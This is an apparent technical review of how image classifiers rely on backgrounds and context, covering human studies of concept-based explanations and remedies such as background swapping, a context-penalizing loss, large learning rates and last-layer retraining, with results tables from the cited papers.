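The background can be useful evidence when the object is hard to see. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 90% of the animals on grass are cows. If an animal on grass is so blurred that its shape doesn't favor either, the grass raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 90%. If the shape is clear enough to make "camel" 999 times as likely as "cow", the grass only lowers the odds of "camel" to 111 to 1. A classifier that weighs the evidence this way becomes much more accurate on unclear animals while losing little accuracy on clear ones.

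The calculation assumes that the 90% still holds. In a place where 90% of the animals on grass are camels, the classifier would get 90% of the blurred animals on grass wrong, compared with half if it ignored the grass.

People use context in a similar way. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), normal surroundings helped people recognize objects, especially small ones. But small objects shown defying gravity were slightly harder to recognize than small objects shown without any surroundings. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that even blurred surroundings helped. For all but the smallest objects tested, blurring the object lowered accuracy more than blurring its surroundings, for both people and a neural network.

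Bersch and colleagues measured how much 35 networks benefit from context. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs, though some of the drop may be because cut-out objects look unnatural. When they removed the object and filled the gap, six representative networks still chose the correct label from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time on average. But backgrounds could also mislead the networks, as accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the least similar classes than onto backgrounds from the most similar ones.

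Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, try to keep the benefit of context while limiting the harm. They train one classifier on a crop around the object and another on the whole picture. One way to combine them is to use the object classifier's prediction if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise the prediction of whichever classifier is more confident. Another is to train a model that weights each classifier separately for each label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

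| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object only | Both, threshold | Both, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, usual backgrounds | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet objects, unusual backgrounds | 81.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Dog breeds, switched backgrounds | 43.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 77.0 |
| Fungi | 43.2 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 48.3 |

The learned weights did best except on the dogs, where they did 14 points worse than the threshold. The training pictures of dogs contained no misleading backgrounds, so the system could not learn when to trust the object classifier.

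The gain for fungi may come from using two classifiers rather than from context, because combining two whole-picture classifiers gave 48.5%. Adding a written record of each fungus's habitat to the object classifier was a cleaner test of context, and it raised accuracy by 4.2 points. For the ImageNet objects, the researchers used the correct label to help locate the object, which wouldn't be possible in practice.

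### Irrelevant features that cancel out

Relying on more irrelevant features can even improve accuracy if they favour different wrong answers. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a brown dog on grass in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. One classifier uses shape and background, and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because cows usually stand on grass. Another uses shape and fur, and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because camels are usually brown. Both classifiers are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly puts dog first.

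Lin and colleagues found many such cases when they averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The averaged network correctly labelled shifted pictures that both originals had got wrong. But misleading features can cancel only when there are at least three possible labels, because with two they all support the same wrong one. Cancellation also fails if a new place changes several features together, as when the grass, fences and hay in a farmyard all suggest a cow.

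### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given picture. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture is for each label, and chooses the label with the highest value of

p(picture | label) × p(label)

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* does this with diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a bird, the researchers add random noise to its photograph. The network then predicts the noise twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". They repeat this with 100 samples of noise and choose the label with the smaller average error.

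Training gives an ordinary classifier little push to learn the bird once it fits most training pictures by their background, but a diffusion model needs both the feathers and the water to predict the noise. The researchers tested this idea on a text task. The updates from typical examples soon almost disappeared in the ordinary classifier but grew slightly during training in the generative one.

Modelling every feature doesn't mean relying on each one equally. The researchers also studied a simple linear generative classifier. If the features vary independently within each class, the weight of a feature is proportional to

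difference between the class averages ÷ variance within a class

Suppose the relevant feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is 2 ÷ 0.0225 = 89. A spurious feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time has averages of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 ÷ 0.36 = 4.4, or 5% of the relevant feature's weight. If the relevant feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight drops to 5.6, and the spurious feature's weight is 80% of that.

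Their simulations support this. When the relevant feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class, the generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands to do the same. At 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. Its advantage therefore depends on the relevant feature being consistent within each class.

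The main experiments used four image benchmarks and one benchmark of online comments. For birds, portraits and comments, the shifted score is accuracy on the worst group. For tumours, it is accuracy at a new hospital, and for satellite images, it is accuracy in the worst region at a later time. The "best rival" is the best of four non-generative methods, including ordinary training. All scores are percentages.

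| Benchmark | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best rival | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Celebrity portraits | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tumours | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

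The generative classifier had the best shifted score on all five benchmarks, but it led by only half a point on the portraits. On familiar data, it was less accurate than an ordinarily trained classifier on the portraits and much less accurate on the comments. It showed clear effective robustness on both. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, it was better on both familiar and shifted data but followed the same trend as the ordinary classifiers. Its large gain on Waterbirds, the benchmark that isolates backgrounds, is therefore about what its higher familiar accuracy would predict.

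The classifiers compared with the generative classifier all started from random weights, which is a severe disadvantage on Waterbirds. An ordinary network that starts from ImageNet weights comes within 5 points of the generative classifier there. The memorization-aware training of Bayat and colleagues, which also needs no background labels, outperforms the generative classifier by about 9 points on Waterbirds and 20 on the portraits. The generative classifier also benefited somewhat from pre-training, because a pretrained network first compressed its images. With a simple compression method fitted to each dataset instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, although its accuracy at the new hospital rose to 93.8%. Pre-training doesn't explain all of the generative classifier's advantage, since fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on the portraits did not close the gap in effective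 robustness.

The generative classifier is also slow. Choosing between two labels takes 200 passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary classifier, and the researchers call the current amount of computation impractical.

Other work suggests caution in crediting the generative objective. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between generative and discriminative objectives within one architecture. A mixture did better than either extreme on all six tests of similarity to human vision. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from test pictures made most networks behave more like people, and suggests that this kind of filtering explains the human-like behaviour of one generative classifier.

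### Retention without reliance

Most of these arguments support keeping more features, but the harm in new contexts comes from relying on irrelevant ones. It is hard to keep those features without relying on them once neurons represent an object and its background together.

A test on the online comments suggests that modelling more features helps only when the network does so separately for each label. The researchers trained text networks of the same size in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with ordinary training, 35.4% when the network also learned to predict the text without knowing the label, and 61.4% with the generative classifier, which models the whole text separately for each label.

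The evidence for keeping more features is strongest when people can train a new final classifier for the new task, as Zhang and Bottou did. Without that step, the classifier may rely on the extra irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones. The improvement at the new hospital suggests that keeping more features can still help overall, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which features produced the improvement.

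Memorizing rare cases could plausibly help in new contexts, but these experiments did not test this. One could take the 1,298 test pictures that Feldman and Zhang found to depend on a single training picture, move their objects to new backgrounds, and check whether that training picture still helps.

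## Can people tell from explanations that a classifier uses too much?

We can't tell from accuracy alone which features a classifier relies on, so researchers have developed many kinds of explanation. The best known is the heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the decision. But if a heatmap highlights a person beside a railway track, we can't tell whether the person's posture, clothing or distance from the rails mattered. A concept-based explanation adds this information by showing other pictures, or pieces of them, that activate the network in a similar way.

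Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as dangerous, and the explanation is five other photographs. If all five show someone within a metre of the rails but in different places, the classifier has probably used the person's distance from the rails and ignored the place. But if they all show the same yard, the yard probably contributed to the decision.

### Choosing the example pictures

The reliability of that inference depends on how the method picks its examples. The older method takes one channel of the network, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position, and keeps the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, object that a channel can respond strongly to a picture without being useful for the decision. Such examples therefore show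 that the network has kept a feature, but not that it relies on that feature to classify.

They rank pictures by relevance instead, which they calculate backwards from the output. Each neuron passes its own relevance on to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed to an input = (its contribution ÷ the neuron's total input) × the neuron's relevance

If gravel supplies a quarter of a neuron's input, it receives a quarter of that neuron's relevance. Relevance can differ greatly from activation. In one network, several channels responded to buttons of any kind. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of that label, while a channel for laptop keys counted against it.

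A repeated background is also weak evidence if the collection has few backgrounds. If 90% of the photographs come from one yard, five photographs picked at random will all show that yard 59% of the time. If half of the collection comes from that yard, the figure is 3%. A viewer who doesn't know how common the yard is can't judge what its repetition means.

The explanation may also fail to match what the network computes. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) found that the improvements in this match reported for recent automatic concept-discovery methods had artificial causes.

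### The railway experiment

Müller and Klausing avoided these problems by simulating both the classifier and its explanations, which let them decide exactly what the example pictures had in common. Their 59 participants first watched a video about concept-based explanation. It warned that examples can be too similar to the original picture, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognize other images.

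Each participant then completed 128 trials. In each one, they saw a photograph of a person near railway tracks with the AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. They then saw five example pictures and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

The examples varied in four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action, and the background. Each feature matched the original photograph either in all five examples or in only two or three. Müller and Klausing used every combination.

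| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants wanted the AI to keep the relevant features, and cared most about distance. The difference for the background was not statistically significant. Someone who wanted a robust classifier should have given higher ratings when the background varied, which would have made that difference negative.

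Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals, because an average near zero could result from two groups with opposite preferences. Of the 59 people, 14 rated constant backgrounds at least five points higher than varied ones, 5 did the reverse, and 40 showed no clear preference.

### Extra features and wrong features

The effect of a constant background on participants' ratings depended on the other features. When distance, direction and action also stayed the same, a constant background made no difference to the ratings. In these trials, the AI seemed to use the background in addition to all the relevant features.

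When distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed constant. This preference was significant in two of the eight combinations of relevant features, one in which only distance varied and one in which distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same.

Müller and Klausing conclude that participants seemed indifferent to overfitting and even encouraged shortcut learning. The ratings fit the claim of indifference well, but the claim that participants encouraged shortcuts goes too far. Participants showed no significant preference when all three relevant features varied and only the background stayed constant, which is the closest imitation of a shortcut. They rewarded a constant background only when the AI had kept the person's action but lost the distance, and that resembles a partly wrong classifier more than one that ignores the person.

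### Why did nobody object?

One explanation that Müller and Klausing offer is that people may have asked which features matter for danger instead of the harder question of what the AI had represented. They may then have ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on a system that only detected people, participants gave it lower ratings when the people it missed were in danger, even though they knew it couldn't judge danger.

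Participants may also have wanted at least something to match when the AI got the distance wrong. Or they may have read the examples as they would read an explanation from another person, who might keep unimportant details the same to make the important difference stand out. Müller and Klausing call this last idea highly speculative.

The ratings don't show whether participants thought the AI had used the background, because nobody asked them. Someone could notice the repeated yard and still rate a correct decision highly. The experiment therefore shows only that people don't mark a classifier down for using an extra feature, not that they can't detect it.

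An earlier experiment did ask people for their reasons. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 participants 60 similar railway scenes, again with a simulated AI and five example pictures per scene. Participants rated the AI, gave the examples a short label and explained their rating.

| What the five examples showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Same position relative to the tracks, same action | 62.8 |
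| Same position, one wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
| Same position, various actions | 54.8 |
| Same action, various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature in common, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

Müller had expected people to value examples with various actions, since these suggest that the AI has learned the general concept of being on the tracks. Participants instead rated them below exact matches and no higher than examples with a consistently wrong action.

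Participants' comments suggest two possible reasons. Fewer than 40% of the labels mentioned an action, so some people may not have noticed that the actions varied. Those who commented on differences among the examples almost always treated them as a fault, and no one who mentioned precision complained that there was too much of it, so they may have thought their task was to check how closely the examples matched. The "exact" matches may also have varied enough already, since they showed different people, clothes and places.

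Participants marked the AI down heavily, giving it the lowest rating in the table, when the examples had only clothing in common with the original. This is further evidence against the idea that people encourage shortcuts. It was an easy case, though, because these examples didn't show the person's relation to the tracks at all.

A better warning might help, but Müller and Klausing doubt that it would be enough. Their participants had heard about excessive similarity, and the repeated background was easy to see. The similarity in a real explanation could be harder to notice, because the examples might show only rural places or only sunny days without ever repeating a scene. But the participants were novices looking at still photographs. Railway experts, or people who build classifiers, might judge the same examples differently.

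### Cases where explanations helped

The studies that Müller and Klausing cite give only narrow support to their claim that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases. The clearest case comes from Achtibat and colleagues, who trained two networks, only one of which learned to use a thick black border around pictures. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and said whether it had affected the decision. With concept-based explanations, they recognized 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With the best of four heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and guessing would give 50% for both.

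These participants knew which feature to look for, whereas people in the railway experiment had to find the repeated feature themselves and then decide that the repetition was bad. The border is also separate from the object, so an explanation method can show it on its own.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps rather than concept-based explanations. Its classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied examples of the classifier's answers, either with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures shown without heatmaps. After three rounds, those who had studied the most helpful heatmaps were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none.

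None of the six heatmap methods helped people with a different classifier, which distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the network has detected as well as where. When a classifier uses the snow instead of the dog, people can tell from the location alone.

Concept-based explanations should show people what a classifier uses, but they did badly in a test reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). The classifier sorted computer-drawn animals into two kinds by the position of their legs, but it had also learned to use colour and the shape of the body's blocks. After unsuitable responses were excluded, the study had 192 participants, who judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the classifier. One group saw concept-based explanations, another saw only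 pictures arranged by the classifier's output, and a third saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to change the classifier's score.

| Explanation | Correct answers overall | Correct about the background |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Pictures sorted by output | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Concept-based | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Most people who saw concept-based explanations thought the background mattered to this classifier, although it was irrelevant to the task and had no consistent effect on the classifier's answers. This is the opposite mistake from overlooking an extra feature that a classifier does use. Participants struggled because colour, shape and posture occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the whole animal doesn't show which of them the classifier uses. Simply sorting pictures by the classifier's output worked much better.

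### Looking for an unknown feature

A tester often doesn't know which irrelevant feature to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, so that the network learned to use the added feature.

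To confirm the dependence, they took pictures that lacked the added signal and that the network had not assigned to the class in question. They then added the signal:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to that class

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, a concept method in which the user names the concept to check, and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a decision. These methods could reveal the tag or the stripes if the tester already suspected them and used pictures that contained them. The blurred background was much harder to find. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even in networks that did not use it.

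They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants weren't warned about the spurious signal, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without an explanation. Even with a warning, only those using the concept method clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the spurious signal is unknown. It argues, more optimistically, that some of these methods may be effective.

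### Changing the background and measuring the effect

A tester who suspects that the background influences the classifier can test this directly instead of inferring it from examples. For the railway classifier, the tester could cut out the person and paste them beside several other stretches of track, keeping their size, posture and distance from the rails the same. The tester then compares the danger scores with those for the same person pasted into another picture of the familiar yard, so that both versions are edited.

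Counting changed labels, as the spurious score does, can miss an extra feature. In a test with clear birds, the earlier bird classifier with weights of 2 and 1 would get a spurious score of 0 and pass as normal. The tester needs to record how much the classifier's score changes and include pictures in which the object is hard to see.

The direction in which the classifier's score changes also matters. When Sixt and colleagues altered one attribute of their drawn animals at a time, changing the background reversed 2.6% of the classifier's answers. Changing the blocks' shape, which the training data had linked to the animals' legs, reversed 3.9%. But changing the shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background did not. Counting only reversed answers would make an attribute with a learned association look much like one that merely disturbs the classifier.

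Software can now carry out much of this search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built around a language model, that proposes a feature the classifier may rely on, generates or edits pictures to vary it, and measures the classifier's response. The program then predicts which new pictures will get high and low scores, and revises its proposal if the predictions fail. When applied to CLIP, it found that classroom backgrounds raised the score for "teacher". Its results depend on the quality of the generated pictures, and it described weaker dependencies less accurately.

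Li and colleagues also tested the program on ten artificial detectors that each depended on two features. When a detector needed both for a full score, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the program identified both in 80% of cases. When either one was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A person changing one feature at a time could make the same mistake, since removing the beach has no effect as long as the bench is wooden. To rule this out, the tester has to try every combination of features, which means 16 versions of every picture for four features with two settings each.

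## What reduces dependence on irrelevant context?

Researchers can reduce a classifier's dependence on the background by changing the training images, the loss or the size of the training steps, or by replacing only the last layer of a trained network. Early stopping, weight averaging, memorization-aware training and generative classifiers can also help under some conditions.

Most tests of these remedies use pictures whose background is correlated with the label. Success on such pictures shows that a remedy works against shortcuts, but the remedy might not help a classifier that has learned an uncorrelated background as an extra feature.

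### Swapping the backgrounds

If every kind of object appears equally often on every kind of background, the background can't predict the label. Photographs of the rare combinations can be expensive or impossible to collect, so Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make them from the existing training pictures:

- A person divides a few hundred pictures into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 pictures in just over four hours.
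- A small network learns from these pictures to find the object in all the others.
- The program cuts out each object, and a second network fills the hole with invented scenery.
- During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object, picks a class at random, and pastes the object onto a background from that class.

The method doesn't need background labels. Its users only have to know that the misleading feature is in the background, not on the object.

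Marking too little of the bird reduces accuracy much more than marking too much. Accuracy hardly fell when the annotations included every square that touched the bird, but it fell sharply when they included only squares that the bird filled completely. Those narrower annotations cut off the bird's edges, and may leave them in the scenery behind other birds. The quality of the invented scenery matters much less. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

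The next table compares background swapping with other methods on Waterbirds. One of these, by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, also edits backgrounds but needs the exact outline of every bird. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after training with and without the 240 pictures of birds on the wrong background.

| Method | ResNet-50, with mismatched pictures | ResNet-50, without | Transformer, with mismatched pictures | Transformer, without |
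|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Exact outlines (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg) | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

Swapping has its largest advantage when there are no mismatched pictures. Group DRO and last-layer retraining both work by giving such pictures more weight, so they need some to start with, whereas swapping creates its own. Group DRO's result here may also be lower than it could be, because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. Other researchers who used background labels to tune it report 91.4%.

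Swapping also helped on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, snow and beach. In its "many-to-many" version, each breed appears in two settings during training and in two others during testing. Accuracy rose from 93.0% to 97.0% on the easy level, from 80.4% to 91.2% on the medium and from 74.9% to 85.7% on the hard. On a similar set of generated pictures of vehicles, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

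### Why did another version of swapping fail?

Setpal and Liu tried a simpler kind of swapping. For each training picture, they added a copy with the object on a background from another class. On the version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird in training, this raised accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds from 38.4% to 92.7%. But it lowered accuracy by 18 to 48 points across the three levels of many-to-many Spawrious, and by 1 point on ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds. They conclude that swapping works for simple tasks and gets worse as tasks become harder.

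The difference may come from how they mixed the pictures. Each original keeps its own background, so half the pictures with a given class's background still show that class. That matches chance when there are two classes, which makes the background uninformative, but with 1,000 classes chance is only 0.1%, so the background remains a very good clue. Roder and Schweighofer train only on recombined pictures and choose the background's class at random, which removes the correlation for any number of classes.

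A network might also learn to tell pasted pictures from originals and keep using the background for originals, where it still matches the label. This would be difficult on Waterbirds, because all of its pictures are pasted together, but probably easier on Spawrious. Neither paper tests these explanations, and they don't fully account for the large drop below ordinary training.

### Penalizing the background's contribution

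Setpal and Liu's main proposal, Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy, changes the loss, not the pictures. It uses the fact that in a common type of convolutional network, each label's score is a sum of contributions from the picture's patches.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores. For the correct label and a rival label k, let c be a patch's contribution to the correct label's score minus its contribution to the rival's. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is then

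loss = log(sum over labels k of exp(−(sum of c over object patches) − (sum of c over background patches)))

where c is 0 when k is the correct label itself. The new loss changes only the background term:

loss = log(sum over labels k of exp(−(sum of c over object patches) + (sum of |c| over background patches)))

Any contribution from the background now raises the loss, even if it favours the correct label. Suppose there are two labels, and the object contributes 2 to the correct one. The losses for three background contributions are:

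| Background contribution | Ordinary loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1, favouring the correct label | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| −1, favouring the wrong label | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Ordinary training therefore rewards a helpful background, while the new loss is lowest when the background contributes nothing.

*Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations* (Adachi and Yamaguchi, 2022) penalizes attention to the background. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that grows with the strength of a heatmap of the network's attention outside the object. Adachi and Yamaguchi computed these heatmaps at four depths of the network. They also trained another network to mark the objects, so that people had to outline them in only a few pictures.

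Setpal and Liu point out that penalties on ordinary heatmaps can fail when there are several labels. Adding the same pattern to every label's heatmap changes the heatmaps but leaves all the probabilities the same, so training could move the heatmaps onto the object without changing what the network's predictions depend on. In a network trained with one earlier method, Setpal and Liu found examples where the ordinary heatmaps highlighted the object, but maps of the differences between labels showed that the prediction came mainly from the background. They call these difference maps ContrastiveCAMs and apply their loss directly to them.

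### What the new loss achieves

The next table shows results for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, using the finer of two map sizes. The background's share is the fraction of the difference map's total absolute value that lies outside the object. All figures are percentages.

| Test pictures | Background's share: ordinary | Background's share: new loss | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: new loss |
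|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, mismatched backgrounds | 58.8 | 9.5 | 38.4 | 79.1 |
| Spawrious, hard many-to-many | 47.3 | 11.0 | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet objects, replaced backgrounds | 28.3 | 9.3 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence, because the loss directly trains the network to lower the background's share. A small share also doesn't rule out background influence. By the last layers, the activations for a patch on the bird can contain information about the surrounding water, and the maps would attribute that information to the bird.

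Along with this improvement, accuracy in familiar contexts fell from 98.5% to 94.4% on Waterbirds and from 82.3% to 81.3% on ImageNet, as we would expect if the background had been helping.

Setpal and Liu also used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes that usually appear in characteristic surroundings, such as baseball players on a playing field. The objects fill only 14% of the picture on average. When a grey rectangle covered the object, the ordinary network still named it correctly 78.4% of the time. The new loss lowered this to 32.4%, far above the 6.7% expected from guessing, so the network still used the surroundings. The new loss also lowered accuracy with the object visible, from 95.8% to 88.5%.

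Hiding the background during training worked less well than the new loss. Networks trained only on the object regions scored 64.4% on mismatched Waterbirds, compared with 79.1% for networks trained with the new loss. Training without backgrounds does not teach a network to ignore them. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on birds against plain grey had similar trouble with full pictures.

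The method needs to know where the object is in each training picture, though not when people use the classifier. Setpal and Liu had accurate outlines for Waterbirds and Hard ImageNet, and used existing segmentation networks for the rest. They describe the method as tolerant of imperfect outlines. To test this, they randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the outlines so that these overlapped the originals by about half. Most of the gain survived on Waterbirds, and more than half survived at the easy and medium levels of Spawrious, but most of it disappeared at the hard level and on ImageNet objects:

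| Test pictures | Ordinary training | New loss, distorted outlines | New loss, original outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, mismatched backgrounds | 38.4 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| Spawrious, easy many-to-many | 89.0 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| Spawrious, medium many-to-many | 73.4 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Spawrious, hard many-to-many | 79.8 | 80.6 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet objects, replaced backgrounds | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.8 |

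The method adds little computation. Training on ImageNet with it took at most 6.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. But it doesn't carry over naturally to vision transformers. They mix information between patches, so a patch in a late layer no longer represents one region of the image.

### Taking larger steps

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates, in most cases until the network labelled every training picture correctly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label no more often than chance. Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy.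 The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates, in percent.

| Task and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, small plain network | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Pairs of digits, ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Celebrity portraits, pretrained transformer (worst group) | 40.9 | 48.2 |

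The effect was small for the simplest network and for the pretrained transformer, and very large for some of the ResNets.

Barsbey and colleagues explain this through exceptions, the pictures in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the exceptions. Large steps make the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network soon becomes confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. Most of the cross-entropy loss then comes from the exceptions.

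For example, take 95 typical pictures and 5 exceptions, and suppose the network scores the label suggested by the spurious feature 1 point higher than the other label. Each picture's push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. This is 0.27 for a typical picture and 0.73 for an exception, so the exceptions supply about 13% of the total push. If all the scores become five times as large, 1 − p falls to 0.007 for a typical picture and rises to 0.99 for an exception, so the exceptions supply 89% of the total.

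High confidence helps only while the network is still getting the exceptions wrong, which is why the network in the earlier calculation of margins kept its spurious feature when it became confident too quickly. Its confidence came from the relevant feature, so it already classified the exceptions correctly and they no longer changed its weights.

The timing of the large learning rate matters too. When Barsbey and colleagues reduced the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the network gained almost the full benefit even if the reduction finished at about step 1,000. They also continued to train ResNet-18s on coloured digits after the networks had fitted every training picture. Accuracy on pictures with unrelated colours hardly changed, whether the learning rate was small or large.

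Raising the learning rate is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no outlines, background labels or extra computation. But training fails if the rate is too high, and choosing the best rate for a new context still requires some pictures from that context. The proposed explanation also requires the training set to include some objects without their usual background, so we shouldn't expect a higher rate to help much when there are no such exceptions.

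Barsbey and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where no shortcuts had been deliberately added, and found that larger learning rates reduced the share of the heatmap that fell on the background. They take this as a sign that ordinary datasets contain hidden spurious correlations. However, larger learning rates could also reduce reliance on backgrounds that have no correlation with the label. Because the researchers didn't swap the backgrounds, we can't tell which features changed the classifiers' decisions.

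### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues leave most of the trained network alone. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

- Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training pictures.
- Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
- Train a new last layer on a smaller set in which every combination of object and background is equally common.

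The smaller set comes from held-out pictures. It contains every picture of the rarest combination and the same number, chosen at random, from each of the others. A penalty on the size of the weights tends to make many of the new layer's weights exactly zero, so the layer can drop irrelevant features. The final weights are the average of ten training runs, each with a different random selection.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, which needs a background label for every training picture. On celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, slightly below Group DRO's 88.9%. Average accuracy on the familiar mix fell by about 4 points on both datasets. As with Setpal and Liu's new loss, the network no longer benefits from backgrounds that match the label.

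Using held-out pictures for the second stage worked significantly better than reusing the training pictures, possibly because of neural collapse. If the training pictures of each class have almost identical representations, birds on the right and wrong backgrounds barely differ, so a new last layer can't learn to correct for the background. The representations of held-out pictures don't collapse in the same way, so a last layer trained on them can learn which features are misleading.

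The researchers also applied the method to ImageNet-9, the nine broad classes that Xiao and colleagues used to measure reliance on backgrounds. They kept a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but replaced its last layer. When they trained the new layer on original pictures, the model correctly classified 92% of objects on plain black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds. Training the layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved both figures. Training it on a mixture of original and random backgrounds also helped, and preserved most of the accuracy on original pictures.

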